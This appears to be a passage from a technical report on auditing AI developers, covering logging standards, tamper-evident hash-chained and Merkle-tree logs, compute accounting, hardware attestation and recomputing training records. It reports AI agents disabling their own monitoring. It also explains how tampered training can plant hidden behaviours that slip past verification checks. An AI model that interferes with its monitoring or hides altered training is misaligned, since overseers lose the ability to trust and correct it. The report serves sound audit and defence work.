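CEN's draft counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so the assistant's release software should write an entry whenever a change goes live without a test result. Otherwise the auditor has to notice the missing result. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log captures the complete decision when several AI agents share a task. If each agent passes on the same session number, the auditor can at least join the separate logs.

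For a training run, ETSI lists the logs, code, configuration files, data samples, test results, hyperparameters (settings that govern how the model learns) and resulting model weights. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) adds each dataset's lineage, meaning where it came from and how the developer changed it. A record should also include the starting model, the start and end times, the computers used and the person who authorised the run. An auditor could then trace the live assistant back to the run that produced it and check, for example, whether the training data included questions from the safety check.

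A release record needs the exact version under discussion and every test result, including failures and repeated attempts. It should name the people who approved the release and those who objected, with their reasons and any conditions they set. The developer should save the documents as the decision-makers saw them, because a risk assessment revised after launch is poor evidence of what the company knew when it made the decision.

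Developers often don't save the figures an auditor would want. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 GitHub projects that showed some concern for aims such as privacy, fairness or safety. They counted 5,733 places where the code used software libraries built for these aims, including 5,120 for privacy and 118 for fairness. The projects' logs left out the measures these libraries produce, such as how differently a model treats two groups of people.

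The counts may reflect a few projects that use a privacy library heavily, and public projects may differ from the internal work of a large AI company. The researchers also surveyed practitioners, but only 22 (0.8%) of those they approached replied. The gap in logging is still striking, because the researchers had selected projects that showed an interest in these questions. If a team calculates a figure during a test and doesn't save it, an auditor can recover it only by repeating the test. Before the work begins, the audit contract should therefore list the figures to save.

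### The unfinished logging standards

An international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, could settle much of this, but it is still a draft. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version that went out for comment in November 2025, describes a log entry as typically containing a time, a source, an event code, the recorded content and a severity level. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that the draft covers error handling, including repeated attempts, fallbacks and recovery steps.

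*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026, while the European draft that defines traceability had only just gone out for comment. Luxembourg's official data sheet, *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), still listed both as under development in July. CEN's catalogue gives planned publication dates of May 30, 2027 for the European standard and June 14, 2027 for the European edition of the international one.

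If the two standards are published on schedule, providers of high-risk systems will have about six months to adapt before the AI Act's logging duties begin to apply in December 2027. Providers have a strong reason to follow a standard that the EU formally recognises, because authorities will presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Until publication, an auditor who wants to use either standard should cite a particular draft in the contract, since the requirements may still change.

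### Where judgement enters

Some rules need almost no interpretation. For example, ComplianceAtlas checks whether a provider keeps its logs long enough by comparing the stated retention period with the six-month legal minimum. Most rules about AI leave more choices to whoever writes the metric.

ACME's metric covers both replies and log entries. Suppose the company pools them into one rate, and a month's data consist of 99,000 log entries without personal data and 1,000 replies, 300 of which contain personal data. The pooled rate is 0.3%, so the assistant passes, although 30% of its replies leak personal data. Separate rates for replies and log entries would reveal the problem. Someone who knows how the assistant works has to see the need for separate rates in advance, because the software will calculate a pooled rate equally well.

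Judgement also determines what the audit leaves out. ETSI assumes that developers can turn the rules they select into measurable tests for any type of AI system, and one of its criteria for including a document is that someone can derive metrics from it. The assessment also excludes any risk that the developer decides to accept. A "conformant" status therefore covers only the remaining rules and risks. Readers could better judge the value of that status if the report listed the exclusions and who approved each one.

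Judging whether a risk decision was reasonable is much harder to automate. Suppose a new version of the assistant gives dangerous help in two of 500 tests, up from one, but wrongly refuses far fewer medical questions. A manager decides to release it. Software can confirm that the manager had the authority to decide, opened the test results and approved the release before it happened. An auditor still has to read the manager's reasons, find out what alternatives the manager considered and compare the decision with similar ones.

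*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can formally satisfy a recording duty and still lack the information needed to judge whether human oversight was possible. An entry with a name, a time and the word "approved" proves only that someone using that account pressed a button. If the log also shows what was on the screen and how long the person spent on it, the auditor can begin to judge whether the approval was more than a formality.

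### Whether continuous auditing needs an initial audit

When it announced the specification, ETSI (2026) argued that point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing. *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (Brown, 2026) agrees, but denies that continuous monitoring can replace point-in-time audits. Shea Brown runs BABL AI, which sells audits, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

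Brown argues that monitoring software may itself be faulty. If one AI model assesses whether another is safe, someone has to check its assessments, and using a third model only raises the same question. At some point an independent person has to examine whether the metrics measure what they should and whether the thresholds are defensible. This audit covers the monitoring, which changes less than the AI system, so Brown expects it to take weeks and to be needed less often.

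Brown was responding to a letter in which Australia's financial regulator, APRA, criticised banks, insurers and pension funds for relying on point-in-time and sample-based checks of AI. APRA also found that many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI. Brown replies that a company without the skills for a single audit also lacks the skills to design reliable monitoring.

ACME's scanner shows why he is largely right. If it misses half of all leaks, running it every week won't reveal this. An auditor could find out by planting 200 fictitious names and phone numbers in test outputs and counting how many the scanner flags. Once a person has designed that test, software can repeat it every week with new fictitious details. The monitoring needs human judgement at the start and after important changes, but much of the checking in between can be automatic.

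ETSI's specification requires an initial review and approval of the metrics and thresholds, repeated after significant changes. The approval comes from "stakeholders", a term that covers anyone with an interest in the system. A third-party auditor has to "verify or formally accept" the developer's choices, so it could accept them without testing anything. In self-assessment, the developer is its own auditor and no outsider has to be involved. Brown therefore goes too far when he presents the specification as conceding the need for an independent initial audit.

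Anyone who wants an independent initial audit therefore has to require it separately. Because the assistant changes 1,000 times in a year, the contract should also define which changes trigger a new review. A new scanner, a looser threshold or a new type of tool should probably trigger one, but a routine rewording of the system prompt need not.

### What logging costs

According to the international draft, logging adds complexity and cost and can slow the system down. Storing text is cheap, however. If the assistant handled ten million uses a day and each entry took up 10 kilobytes, enough for a few pages, six months of entries would fill about 18 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost less than $400 a month. If each use were instead an agent's working session, with files and screenshots that took up 10 megabytes, storage would cost nearly $370,000 a month.

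Engineering is likely to be the larger cost for a text assistant. Staff have to connect the release software, filters and tools to the log, keep the entries searchable, and update the measurements as the product changes. They also have to decide what happens when the log fails. CEN's text of the international draft requires the technical documentation to cover this, and gives a full log memory as its example. Stopping the assistant when its log is full will annoy customers, but letting it run will leave a gap in the evidence. A sensible compromise might be for the assistant to keep answering simple questions but suspend risky actions such as sending emails.

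*Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that keeping records can have harmful effects that organisations need to mitigate. For instance, staff who know an auditor will read the release record may write blander reasons and raise their doubts only in conversation. An auditor can compensate by interviewing staff confidentially.

Anyone who steals a complete log of an assistant's conversations can read what users asked about their health, work and families. The developer can reduce this risk by recording times, versions and filter decisions for every use, but encrypting the conversations and deleting them sooner than those records. Someone outside the product team could hold the key and decrypt only the conversations that the auditor selects at random. Storing a cryptographic hash instead of a conversation protects privacy better, but the auditor can only use the hash to confirm that a text supplied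 later is the original, and can't recover a deleted text from it.

Keeping logs only briefly can conflict with safety. CEN's draft bases the retention period on the kind of harm involved. If the harm would be irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify it and trace its cause. That could take years for a biased hiring tool, since a rejected applicant may not suspect anything until others compare their experiences. The developer could keep the details of each decision for that long while replacing applicants' names with codes.

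Trade secrets are most at risk in the records of training runs, which reveal the data mix and settings that a competitor would like to copy. ETSI allows different versions of the documentation for different audiences. A conformity assessment body receives test protocols, results and audit logs, a regulator receives the system's status and any deviations, and the public receives summaries. Developers can also mark items as confidential. In the ACME example, the scanning method is confidential but the 0.5% threshold is not. Someone who sees only the threshold can't tell how many leaks the scanner misses, so the auditor needs access to the method too, if necessary only on the developer's premises.

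## Establishing that records are unaltered, complete and true

An auditor may have no good reason to trust a log even if every useful field is filled in, because the developer's own systems wrote the entries. Suppose the assistant's release log shows that change 412 passed the safety check at 14:05 on March 3. To rely on this entry, the auditor has to establish where it came from, that it dates from March 3, and that nobody has edited it since. They also need to know that the log contains the other changes, that the developer couldn't have switched off the recording, and that the assistant really passed.

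### Six conditions for relying on a record

| Condition | Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Known origin | Trace the entry to the machine and account that wrote it | Someone typed the result into a spreadsheet, and nobody can find the original |
| Made at the time | Check that an outsider held a hash of the entry soon after the event | An engineer writes March's results in December, just before the audit |
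| Unaltered | Recalculate the log's hashes and compare them with a summary that an outsider received earlier | A "fail" has become a "pass", and the summaries no longer match |
| Complete | Find events in a source outside the log and look for their entries | A cloud provider billed for a training run that has no entry |
| Beyond the auditee's control | Try to stop or edit the recorder from the accounts that staff and AI agents use | An administrator pauses the log for 20 minutes and no alarm goes off |
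| True when entered | Repeat the check, or compare its result with other evidence | The software wrote "pass" after a test that had crashed |

A log can be unaltered and still contain a false entry, or contain only true entries and still lack an important one. If the developer claims that every change passed, the auditor should worry most about missing entries. If the claim is about one model's score, the auditor should worry more about whether the test ran as described.

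Financial auditors face similar questions about a company's books. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence for public companies, treats evidence as more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtained it directly, or if it is an original rather than a copy. An auditor who uses information the company produced must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. Similarly, collecting more log entries from a faulty program doesn't make them better evidence.

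An auditor of an AI developer will mostly have to test controls, because the developer's systems record millions of entries a day. The accounting standard is less strict than the fifth condition in the table, because it lets auditors use records from systems the company runs as long as the company's own controls over them work. These controls can stop a careless or dishonest employee, but they protect less against senior managers who want a false record, since managers can order someone to override the controls.

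### Where a record came from and when

The release software can show that it wrote an entry by adding a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The signature identifies only the key, not the person or program that used it, so any engineer who can copy the key can sign a false result. The key should therefore be stored in hardware that prevents anyone from extracting it.

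An auditor who received a hash of the entry on March 3 knows that the entry existed by then. This rules out backdating, but the developer could still have written the result before the test. To prevent that, the auditor can send the developer a new random number every morning and require the safety check to use it to choose the day's questions, so that nobody can produce the answers before the number arrives.

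In 2026, anonymous posts made allegations against Delve, a start-up whose software automates compliance work. Some of its customers sought SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor assesses how a company protects its customers' data, often over an observation period of several months. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the posts alleged that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and that reports described controls as effective when evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response tests was missing. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds the allegations that the company generated identical reports and fabricated evidence of security controls.

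Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that Delve issues no audit reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. It describes the company's ready-made board minutes and policies as templates that customers must review and complete. Delve's founders called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory. The press coverage does not establish whether the allegations are true.

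Delve says that it gives auditors a dashboard on which to review the evidence, and that customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. An auditor who looked only at the dashboard would depend entirely on what the customer and its supplier had put there. For example, a customer could file a legitimate template for board minutes unchanged, as the record of a meeting that never took place. The auditor could find out by asking the directors separately what they discussed, or by checking their calendars.

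### How hashes reveal a change

The cryptographic hashes that let an auditor compare two model files can also protect a log. A common standard, SHA-256, turns a record of any length into a 32-byte hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash.

Suppose the assistant's log has four records. Changes 1, 3 and 4 passed the safety check, change 2 failed, and the developer later wants to turn that failure into a pass. If the developer stores a separate hash beside each record, it can edit record 2 and replace its hash, and nothing else in the log will look wrong. A *hash chain* prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one. Writing H for the hash function:

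- c1 = H(record 1)
- c2 = H(c1, record 2)
- c3 = H(c2, record 3)
- c4 = H(c3, record 4)

Editing record 2 changes c2, which changes c3, which changes c4. An auditor who kept the original c4 can recalculate the chain from the developer's records and see that the result differs. The auditor needs to keep only c4, however long the log becomes.

The drawback of a chain is that checking one record means working through all the later ones. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the example of a log with 80 million events, where proving that a randomly chosen event is present might take 800 megabytes of data. Their own design needs 3 kilobytes. It builds on the *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs instead of in a line:

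- h1, h2, h3 and h4 are the hashes of the four records
- h12 = H(h1, h2)
- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(h12, h34)

The root is a summary of the whole log. Editing record 2 changes h2, then h12, then the root.

### Proving that a record is present and that the past is unchanged

Suppose the auditor holds the root and asks for record 3. The developer sends the record together with h4 and h12. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34. If the result equals the root, record 3 is in the log exactly as the developer sent it. This is an *inclusion proof*, and here it requires two hashes from the developer. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the other three records.

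Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,000 records needs 10 hashes, and one for a billion records needs about 30, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Real proofs are larger, partly because a working system also has to send the record itself and other data.

A second kind of proof, called a *consistency proof*, compares two versions of the same log. Suppose the auditor received the summary h12 when the log had only two records. The log now has four records and a new root, so the developer sends h34. The auditor combines h12 with h34, and if the result equals the new root, the first two records are unchanged and in the same order. A developer that had edited record 2 could not find any value to send in place of h34 that would produce the new root. When the old length is not a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes but works the same way.

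Both names come from Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for the certificates that help browsers confirm they have reached the real version of a website. Crosby and Wallach call the proofs membership and incremental proofs. Certificate Transparency uses the kind of tree they describe, as Nordberg noted in *Auditable logs?* (2014). The method has therefore long been used on a large scale.

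Their design has two further features that suit an AI audit. First, records can carry attributes, such as "failed" or "filter switched off", that become part of the hashes higher up in the tree. An auditor can then ask for every filter override in March and verify that the developer has provided all those that were logged. Second, the developer can delete old records, such as users' conversations, under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

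Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, with signatures taking up most of the processing time. When the signatures were moved elsewhere, it handled 10,500 events a second. By comparison, an assistant used ten million times a day averages about 116 uses a second.

### Why outsiders must hold the summaries

A developer that keeps the only copy of the root can edit record 2, quickly recalculate every hash above it, and present a consistent log. Only someone who has the old root can detect the edit from the hashes. The developer therefore has to send each new root to witnesses it does not control.

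How often the developer sends a root determines how long a record remains open to editing. If the developer sends one every evening, an engineer can change a morning entry until that evening. Sending one every minute removes most of that time, and a year of roots takes up only about 17 megabytes.

One witness may not be enough, because the developer could keep two logs. It might show the auditor a log in which change 2 passed and show a regulator a log in which it failed. Each log would be consistent with its own earlier roots, so neither outsider would notice the discrepancy unless they compared roots. Crosby and Wallach suggest that witnesses exchange roots, or that the logger publish each root where everyone will see the same one. They assume that at least one auditor cannot be corrupted and that someone regularly asks for proofs, since a developer that knows nobody will check a root can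 tamper with the records behind it.

Roots would solve a problem with the Illinois law, which lets a developer forbid its auditor from keeping copies of documents. The auditor could keep a 32-byte root, which reveals practically nothing about the records, and use it the next year to check whether the developer has altered them. An audit contract should explicitly grant this right, because a strict security protocol might otherwise forbid keeping even a root.

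A hash cannot prevent a developer from destroying its log, which would leave the auditor with a root but no records to compare with it. The developer can reduce this risk by storing an encrypted copy with a third party, and the contract can treat the loss of records as a violation in itself. Otherwise, a developer with something serious to hide might accept the embarrassment of losing its log rather than let the auditor see it.

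### Testing for completeness in two directions

A Merkle tree protects only the records that someone has put into it, and Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that insiders may act without logging what they do. The PCAOB standard likewise separates existence, meaning that the recorded transactions took place, from completeness, meaning that every transaction that should be recorded has been. To test existence, the auditor has to start from the records and look for evidence that the transactions happened. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from evidence of transactions and check that they were recorded.

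To test existence, the auditor draws entries from the log and looks for evidence that the events happened. For a change to the assistant, the auditor looks for the version that went live and some trace of the safety check, such as the computing time it used. This method, which accountants call vouching, can reveal invented entries but not missing ones.

To test whether a log is complete, the auditor takes events from another source and checks that each has an entry in the log, a method accountants call tracing. If an engineer weakened the filter without logging the change, the auditor might learn of it from a customer's complaint, a message between engineers or a sudden drop in refusals. The source has to be independent of the log, because a report generated from the log has the same gaps.

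The auditor can create some of these events itself. For example, it could send 300 requests from ordinary customer accounts, note the times, and later ask for an inclusion proof for each. If all 300 are in the log, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log misses less than about 1% of similar requests. That result would not apply to requests that take another route. The bug that METR found at Anthropic affected calls by sub-agents inside the company, so test requests from customer accounts would have missed it.

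Changes to the assistant need a different test because only the developer can make them. The auditor could take a hash of the live filter settings at random moments and match each one to a logged change. With 60 such checks in a year, the auditor would have a 56% chance of discovering an unlogged setting that stayed in place for five days. The hash has to come from a machine the auditor has reason to trust.

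Comparing two sources also gives a rough estimate of how many changes a log is missing. Suppose the auditor finds 200 changes in engineers' messages and customer complaints, and 190 of them are in the log. This suggests the log is missing about 5% of all changes, so a log with 1,000 entries probably lacks about 53. The true number may well be higher, because an engineer who deliberately leaves a change out of the log is unlikely to discuss it in messages.

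A developer can also make unlogged events useless. Major browsers reject a website's certificate unless it carries signed evidence that a public log has accepted it, so a company that issues certificates gains little by leaving one out of the log. The assistant's servers could likewise refuse to load any change without an inclusion proof. The auditor would still need to check that the servers enforce this rule and that nobody can bypass it, but that is a much smaller task than searching a year of messages for missing changes.

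### Compute accounting

Training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which leave traces outside the developer's logs. *Compute accounting* means tracking what all of a developer's computing hardware was used for, so that undisclosed work shows as a gap. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power among the non-public information that auditors should receive. The method resembles balancing a bank account. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month:

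| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Logged training runs | 40 |
| Answering users | 20 |
| Logged experiments | 6 |
| Idle or under repair | 4 |
| Unexplained | 2 |
| Total available | 72 |

Whether the unexplained 2 million chip-hours matter depends on what someone could do with them. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the gap is about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is 3% of the 10^26 operations at which a model comes under the Illinois, New York and California laws, so a developer would need almost three years of such monthly gaps to hide a training run of that size. Retraining a finished model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less computing and would fit easily into one month's gap. Rewording a system prompt takes almost none. Compute accounting is therefore a good way to look for secret large models, but it can't detect the unlogged filter change.

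The total and the individual lines both need support from outside the developer:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and delivery records from suppliers | Rented or purchased chips that are absent from the developer's inventory | What the chips did, and chips from a supplier the auditor doesn't know about |
| Electricity meters | Chips that ran while the log listed them as idle | Small jobs, and often whether busy chips were training a model or answering users |
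| Network equipment | Traffic from unlisted machines, or a large file such as a model leaving the building | The content of encrypted traffic, and work that stays on one machine |

The electricity check works best on large discrepancies. Suppose a busy chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and an idle one draws 0.4. If the log lists 20,000 of the 100,000 chips as idle on a Sunday, the site should draw about 104 megawatts. A reading of 120 megawatts would mean that all the chips were busy. If only 1,000 of the chips logged as idle were working, the reading would rise by less than 1%, which a warm afternoon could also cause.

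A supplier's bill is less independent evidence if it reaches the auditor through the developer, which might have edited it. Under the PCAOB standard, when a company gives an auditor electronic information that came from an outside source, the auditor must find out where it came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test whether the company has modified it, or test the controls meant to prevent changes. This requirement applies to fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). An auditor of an AI developer can avoid much of this work by asking the cloud provider or electricity company to send the figures directly. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud bills, but it still buys its chips and usually its electricity from others.

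The totals can agree even if a developer has labeled a secret training run as "experiments" or "answering users." The auditor therefore also has to check what individual jobs did, for instance by repeating a sample of the recorded computations. If the bills and the log disagree, the accounting standard requires the auditor to resolve the inconsistency and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. An AI audit contract should require the same and set a deadline for the developer to explain the discrepancy.

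### Keeping the recorder out of reach

All these checks are easier if the people and programs recorded in a log cannot turn it off. In many companies, the engineers who run a system can also administer its log, because they use it to find faults. The audit log should be separate from that one, and the release software and the assistant should be able to add entries to it but not edit or delete them. Someone outside the product team should control its settings.

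The recorder must also be placed where the recorded activity can't bypass it. If the assistant's own code sends each entry, a change to that code can leave entries out. The assistant can't skip the recording if all requests have to pass through a separate gateway that writes the entries, though the gateway can't record what happens inside the assistant. The recorder can also write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, so that a missing entry shows it stopped. Without these regular entries, an interruption would look the same as a period without activity.

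These precautions apply to AI systems as much as to staff. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026), so a system must not be able to interfere with its own recorder. The auditor should test this by using an agent's actual permissions to try to turn off the recorder, change its settings and redirect its alerts. Failed attempts are much stronger evidence than a written policy that forbids these actions.

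### Attestation and audits inside protected hardware

A developer that owns the machines can replace the recorder with a program that looks the same and leaves out inconvenient events. *Attestation* lets an auditor detect this. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved recorder. If the developer has changed even one line of code, the hashes differ.

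Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extend the idea to the audit itself. They use a trusted execution environment, a protected area that encrypts its memory and keeps even the machine's owner from looking in or interfering. The audit runs in these steps:

1. The protected area starts from published software, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The auditor and the developer each check the attestation.
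2. The developer sends in its model and the auditor sends in its test, both encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.
3. The test runs, and the hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When the developer later offers the model to users, another protected area loads it, compares its hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

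The developer never sees the test questions, and the auditor never sees the model's parameters. This would give the auditor the sealed machine needed to keep a test secret and a way to check that users get the model that passed. However, only a single overall result leaves the protected area, so the auditor can't look at an individual answer that seems strange.

The prototype shows that the scheme works on a small scale. Schnabl and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which they had to compress, on Amazon's protected hardware and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. In one test, it gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the prompts, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, a difference of one prompt. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed model 58.9%. An audit of a compressed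 model can therefore misjudge the full model, even if the hardware proves that the compressed model was made from it.

The protected version was also slow and expensive. It wrote 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. Its cost for 100,000 tokens was $5.80, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor without protection switched on. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not test this. They also noted that such chips could not yet be combined to run models too large for one chip, which include the most capable models.

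Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Researchers have compromised such hardware, so a valid attestation is strong evidence but not proof. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on products from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. Using several products makes a false result harder to produce but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of them would expose the model and the test.

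In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues concluded that the two highest of their four assurance levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer. An audit that relies on attestation today should therefore not promise to rule out such deception. Attestation also covers only the machines that provide it. A developer could run an attested recorder on every machine it has disclosed and do secret work on others, so the auditor still needs compute accounting.

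### Whether the entry was true in the first place

A signed, complete and unaltered log can still contain entries that were wrong when they were written. For example, a bug in the safety check might record a pass whenever the test times out. The auditor can look for such faults by submitting a version of the assistant that ought to fail, such as one with its filter turned off, and checking the log entry. If the entry is a pass, every earlier pass is in doubt. The auditor should use a copy of the assistant that no customer can reach, and should not tell the team that runs the check.

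To check that a recorded result is true, the auditor can rerun the safety check on the saved version of the model and compare the results. If the log shows 498 refusals out of 500 and the auditor gets 496, normal variation in the model's answers can account for the difference, but a result of 430 needs another explanation. The auditor can repeat the test only if the developer has kept the exact version, the questions and the settings.

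People write some of the most important entries, such as the reason for switching off a filter, and no automated check can confirm that an engineer gave the real reason. Under the PCAOB standard, answers from a company's staff are not enough on their own to show that a control works, so the auditor should compare the stated reason with messages from the same hour and with what happened next. If an engineer cited a false alarm as the reason for switching off a filter for 20 minutes, the log should show an alarm shortly before, and the requests that went through in those 20 minutes should look harmless.

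## Checking records by recomputing a sample of the work

An auditor who reruns the safety check tests one entry in the log. *Recomputation* applies the same idea to training and running a model. The developer commits to a continuous record of its computations, and the auditor later repeats a random part of them and checks whether the result matches the record. Suppose the assistant's developer claims that it trained a new version only on a listed set of data, but engineers also used the safety check's questions and left them off the list. The log could still pass every test for tampering, but an auditor who repeated the affected parts of the training with the listed data would get results that differ from the recorded ones.

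### Fingerprints, transcripts and inspected chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed this combination so that governments could enforce limits on large training runs, both on companies and on each other. Training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) in many small steps, each of which depends on the one before. The weights at any moment are therefore an almost unique product of all the data and settings used so far. The scheme has four steps:

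1. At random moments, software built into each chip records a hash of the weights in the chip's memory, which serves as a *fingerprint*. The developer doesn't know when this will happen, so it can't load false weights in time.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the settings, the data in the order used, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
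3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners, look for signs of tampering and collect the fingerprints.
4. The developer produces the transcript behind each fingerprint. On machines that both sides trust, inspectors repeat short stretches of the training and check that they lead to the recorded weights. They then compare the transcript with the rules.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check each year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run, if each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average. The figures assume that the developer continues the run to at least twice the permitted size, because a fingerprint recorded before the run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

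| Limit on a training run, in operations | Owner of 1,000 chips | Owner of 100,000 chips | Owner of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (the size of GPT-3's training) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | Too few chips for such a run | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. If the limit is 1.3 × 10^26 operations, a run of twice that size would occupy about 4,000 more chips for a year than a run at the limit. That is 4% of a stock of 100,000, so 60 random inspections will probably include at least one of those chips. This limit is slightly above the 10^26 operations at which the Illinois, New York and California laws apply. For a limit of 10^25 operations and 10 million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

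The scheme is still a design, with open problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Some chips would have to be exempt because they run other work, such as climate models. The hardest problem is that a developer that has broken the rules can try to construct a false transcript that leads to the right fingerprint.

### Forged training records

The practice of repeating short stretches of training comes from *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to establish who had trained a model. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the record if the new weights are close enough to the saved ones. Shavit notes that later papers showed how to forge records that pass.

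One weakness is that the verifier must decide when a recomputed result is "close enough" to the record. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hired computing company that secretly alters a client's training to change particular answers the model gives. The company made each alteration as strong as the verifier's check would allow. With 2,000 training steps between checkpoints, a check on the overall distance between weights let every attack succeed on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. A single distance can hide a change concentrated in a few weights. *OVIG* instead compares gradients, which give the direction and amount by which training would change each weight next, and examines how the differences are distributed. This check stopped all the attacks.

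*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the main safeguards that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 for proving which data went into a model. The initial weights and the order of the data must be verifiably random, so that the developer can't choose them to get a result it wants. The verifier also checks that each checkpoint does unusually well on the data used just before it was saved, since models tend to memorise recent examples.

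Both safeguards have limits. When Su and colleagues applied a memorisation check to their attack on Qwen3-4B, 86% of attempts succeeded, the same share as with no check. A random data order is impossible in some kinds of reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it learns.

The training program itself can also be written to ignore the data and overwrite the weights with values prepared in advance. An auditor who reran it would still get a perfect match. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the program to have the standard structure of training and replacing the part that calculates gradients with a version known to be correct. They acknowledge that such defences are rules of thumb and that new attacks could defeat them.

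### How much of the work to repeat

Suppose the record of the assistant's training has 10,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100 of them. By the formula for short lists, an auditor who repeats 295 random segments, about 3% of the work, has a 95% chance of including a false one. If only ten segments are false, the auditor has to repeat 2,589 for the same chance. If only one is false, repeating 295 gives a 3% chance of finding it, and the auditor would have to repeat 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95% chance.

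A developer that skips work to save money has to skip a lot to save much, so a small sample will probably catch it. Planting a hidden behaviour can take much less tampering. Su and colleagues tampered with 100 of 10,000 training steps for each of ten answers they wanted to change in an image classifier. All ten changed, but the model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, too little to raise suspicion in an ordinary test.

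A developer could also join the records of two different training runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would fail when recomputed, so a random sample would probably miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as a search for abrupt jumps in the weights, and recomputing only a sample.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) measured how well sampling works in a prototype. They trained small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, simulated cheating by inventing part of the record, and recomputed ten segments from each run.

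| Share of the record invented | Share of cheats expected to escape, at most | Share that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

The 49% comes from one type of network, for which 22 of 45 cheats escaped. In 21 of those cases, the ten draws missed every invented segment. In the remaining case, the auditor drew a segment that was partly genuine, and its error fell within the tolerance. Recomputing 29 segments instead of ten should catch 95% of cheats who invent a tenth of the record.

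Checking summary statistics could not replace repeating the work. The cheaters filled the gaps with slightly altered copies of their own genuine statistics, and three automatic detectors did little better than chance at distinguishing these runs from honest ones. The prototype did not include forgers who adapt to the check.

The auditor should draw the segments only after the developer has committed to the whole record. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the auditor draws a fixed number of segments a few at a time during training, the developer can safely invent everything after the last draw. The remedy, as with a fixed quota of visits, is to select each segment independently with a set probability.

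In Su and colleagues' test, five verifiers each recomputed the same 5% of the recorded work, which added 14.3% to the computing cost. The test trained only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion parameters, so the cost of checking a large model trained in full could be quite different. Their scheme also requires the company doing the computing to pay a deposit, which it can lose if a segment fails the check. For this small job, the deposit needed to deter cheating was about $2,436 if verifiers checked 1% of the segments and $256 if they checked 10%.

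### Why honest repetitions differ

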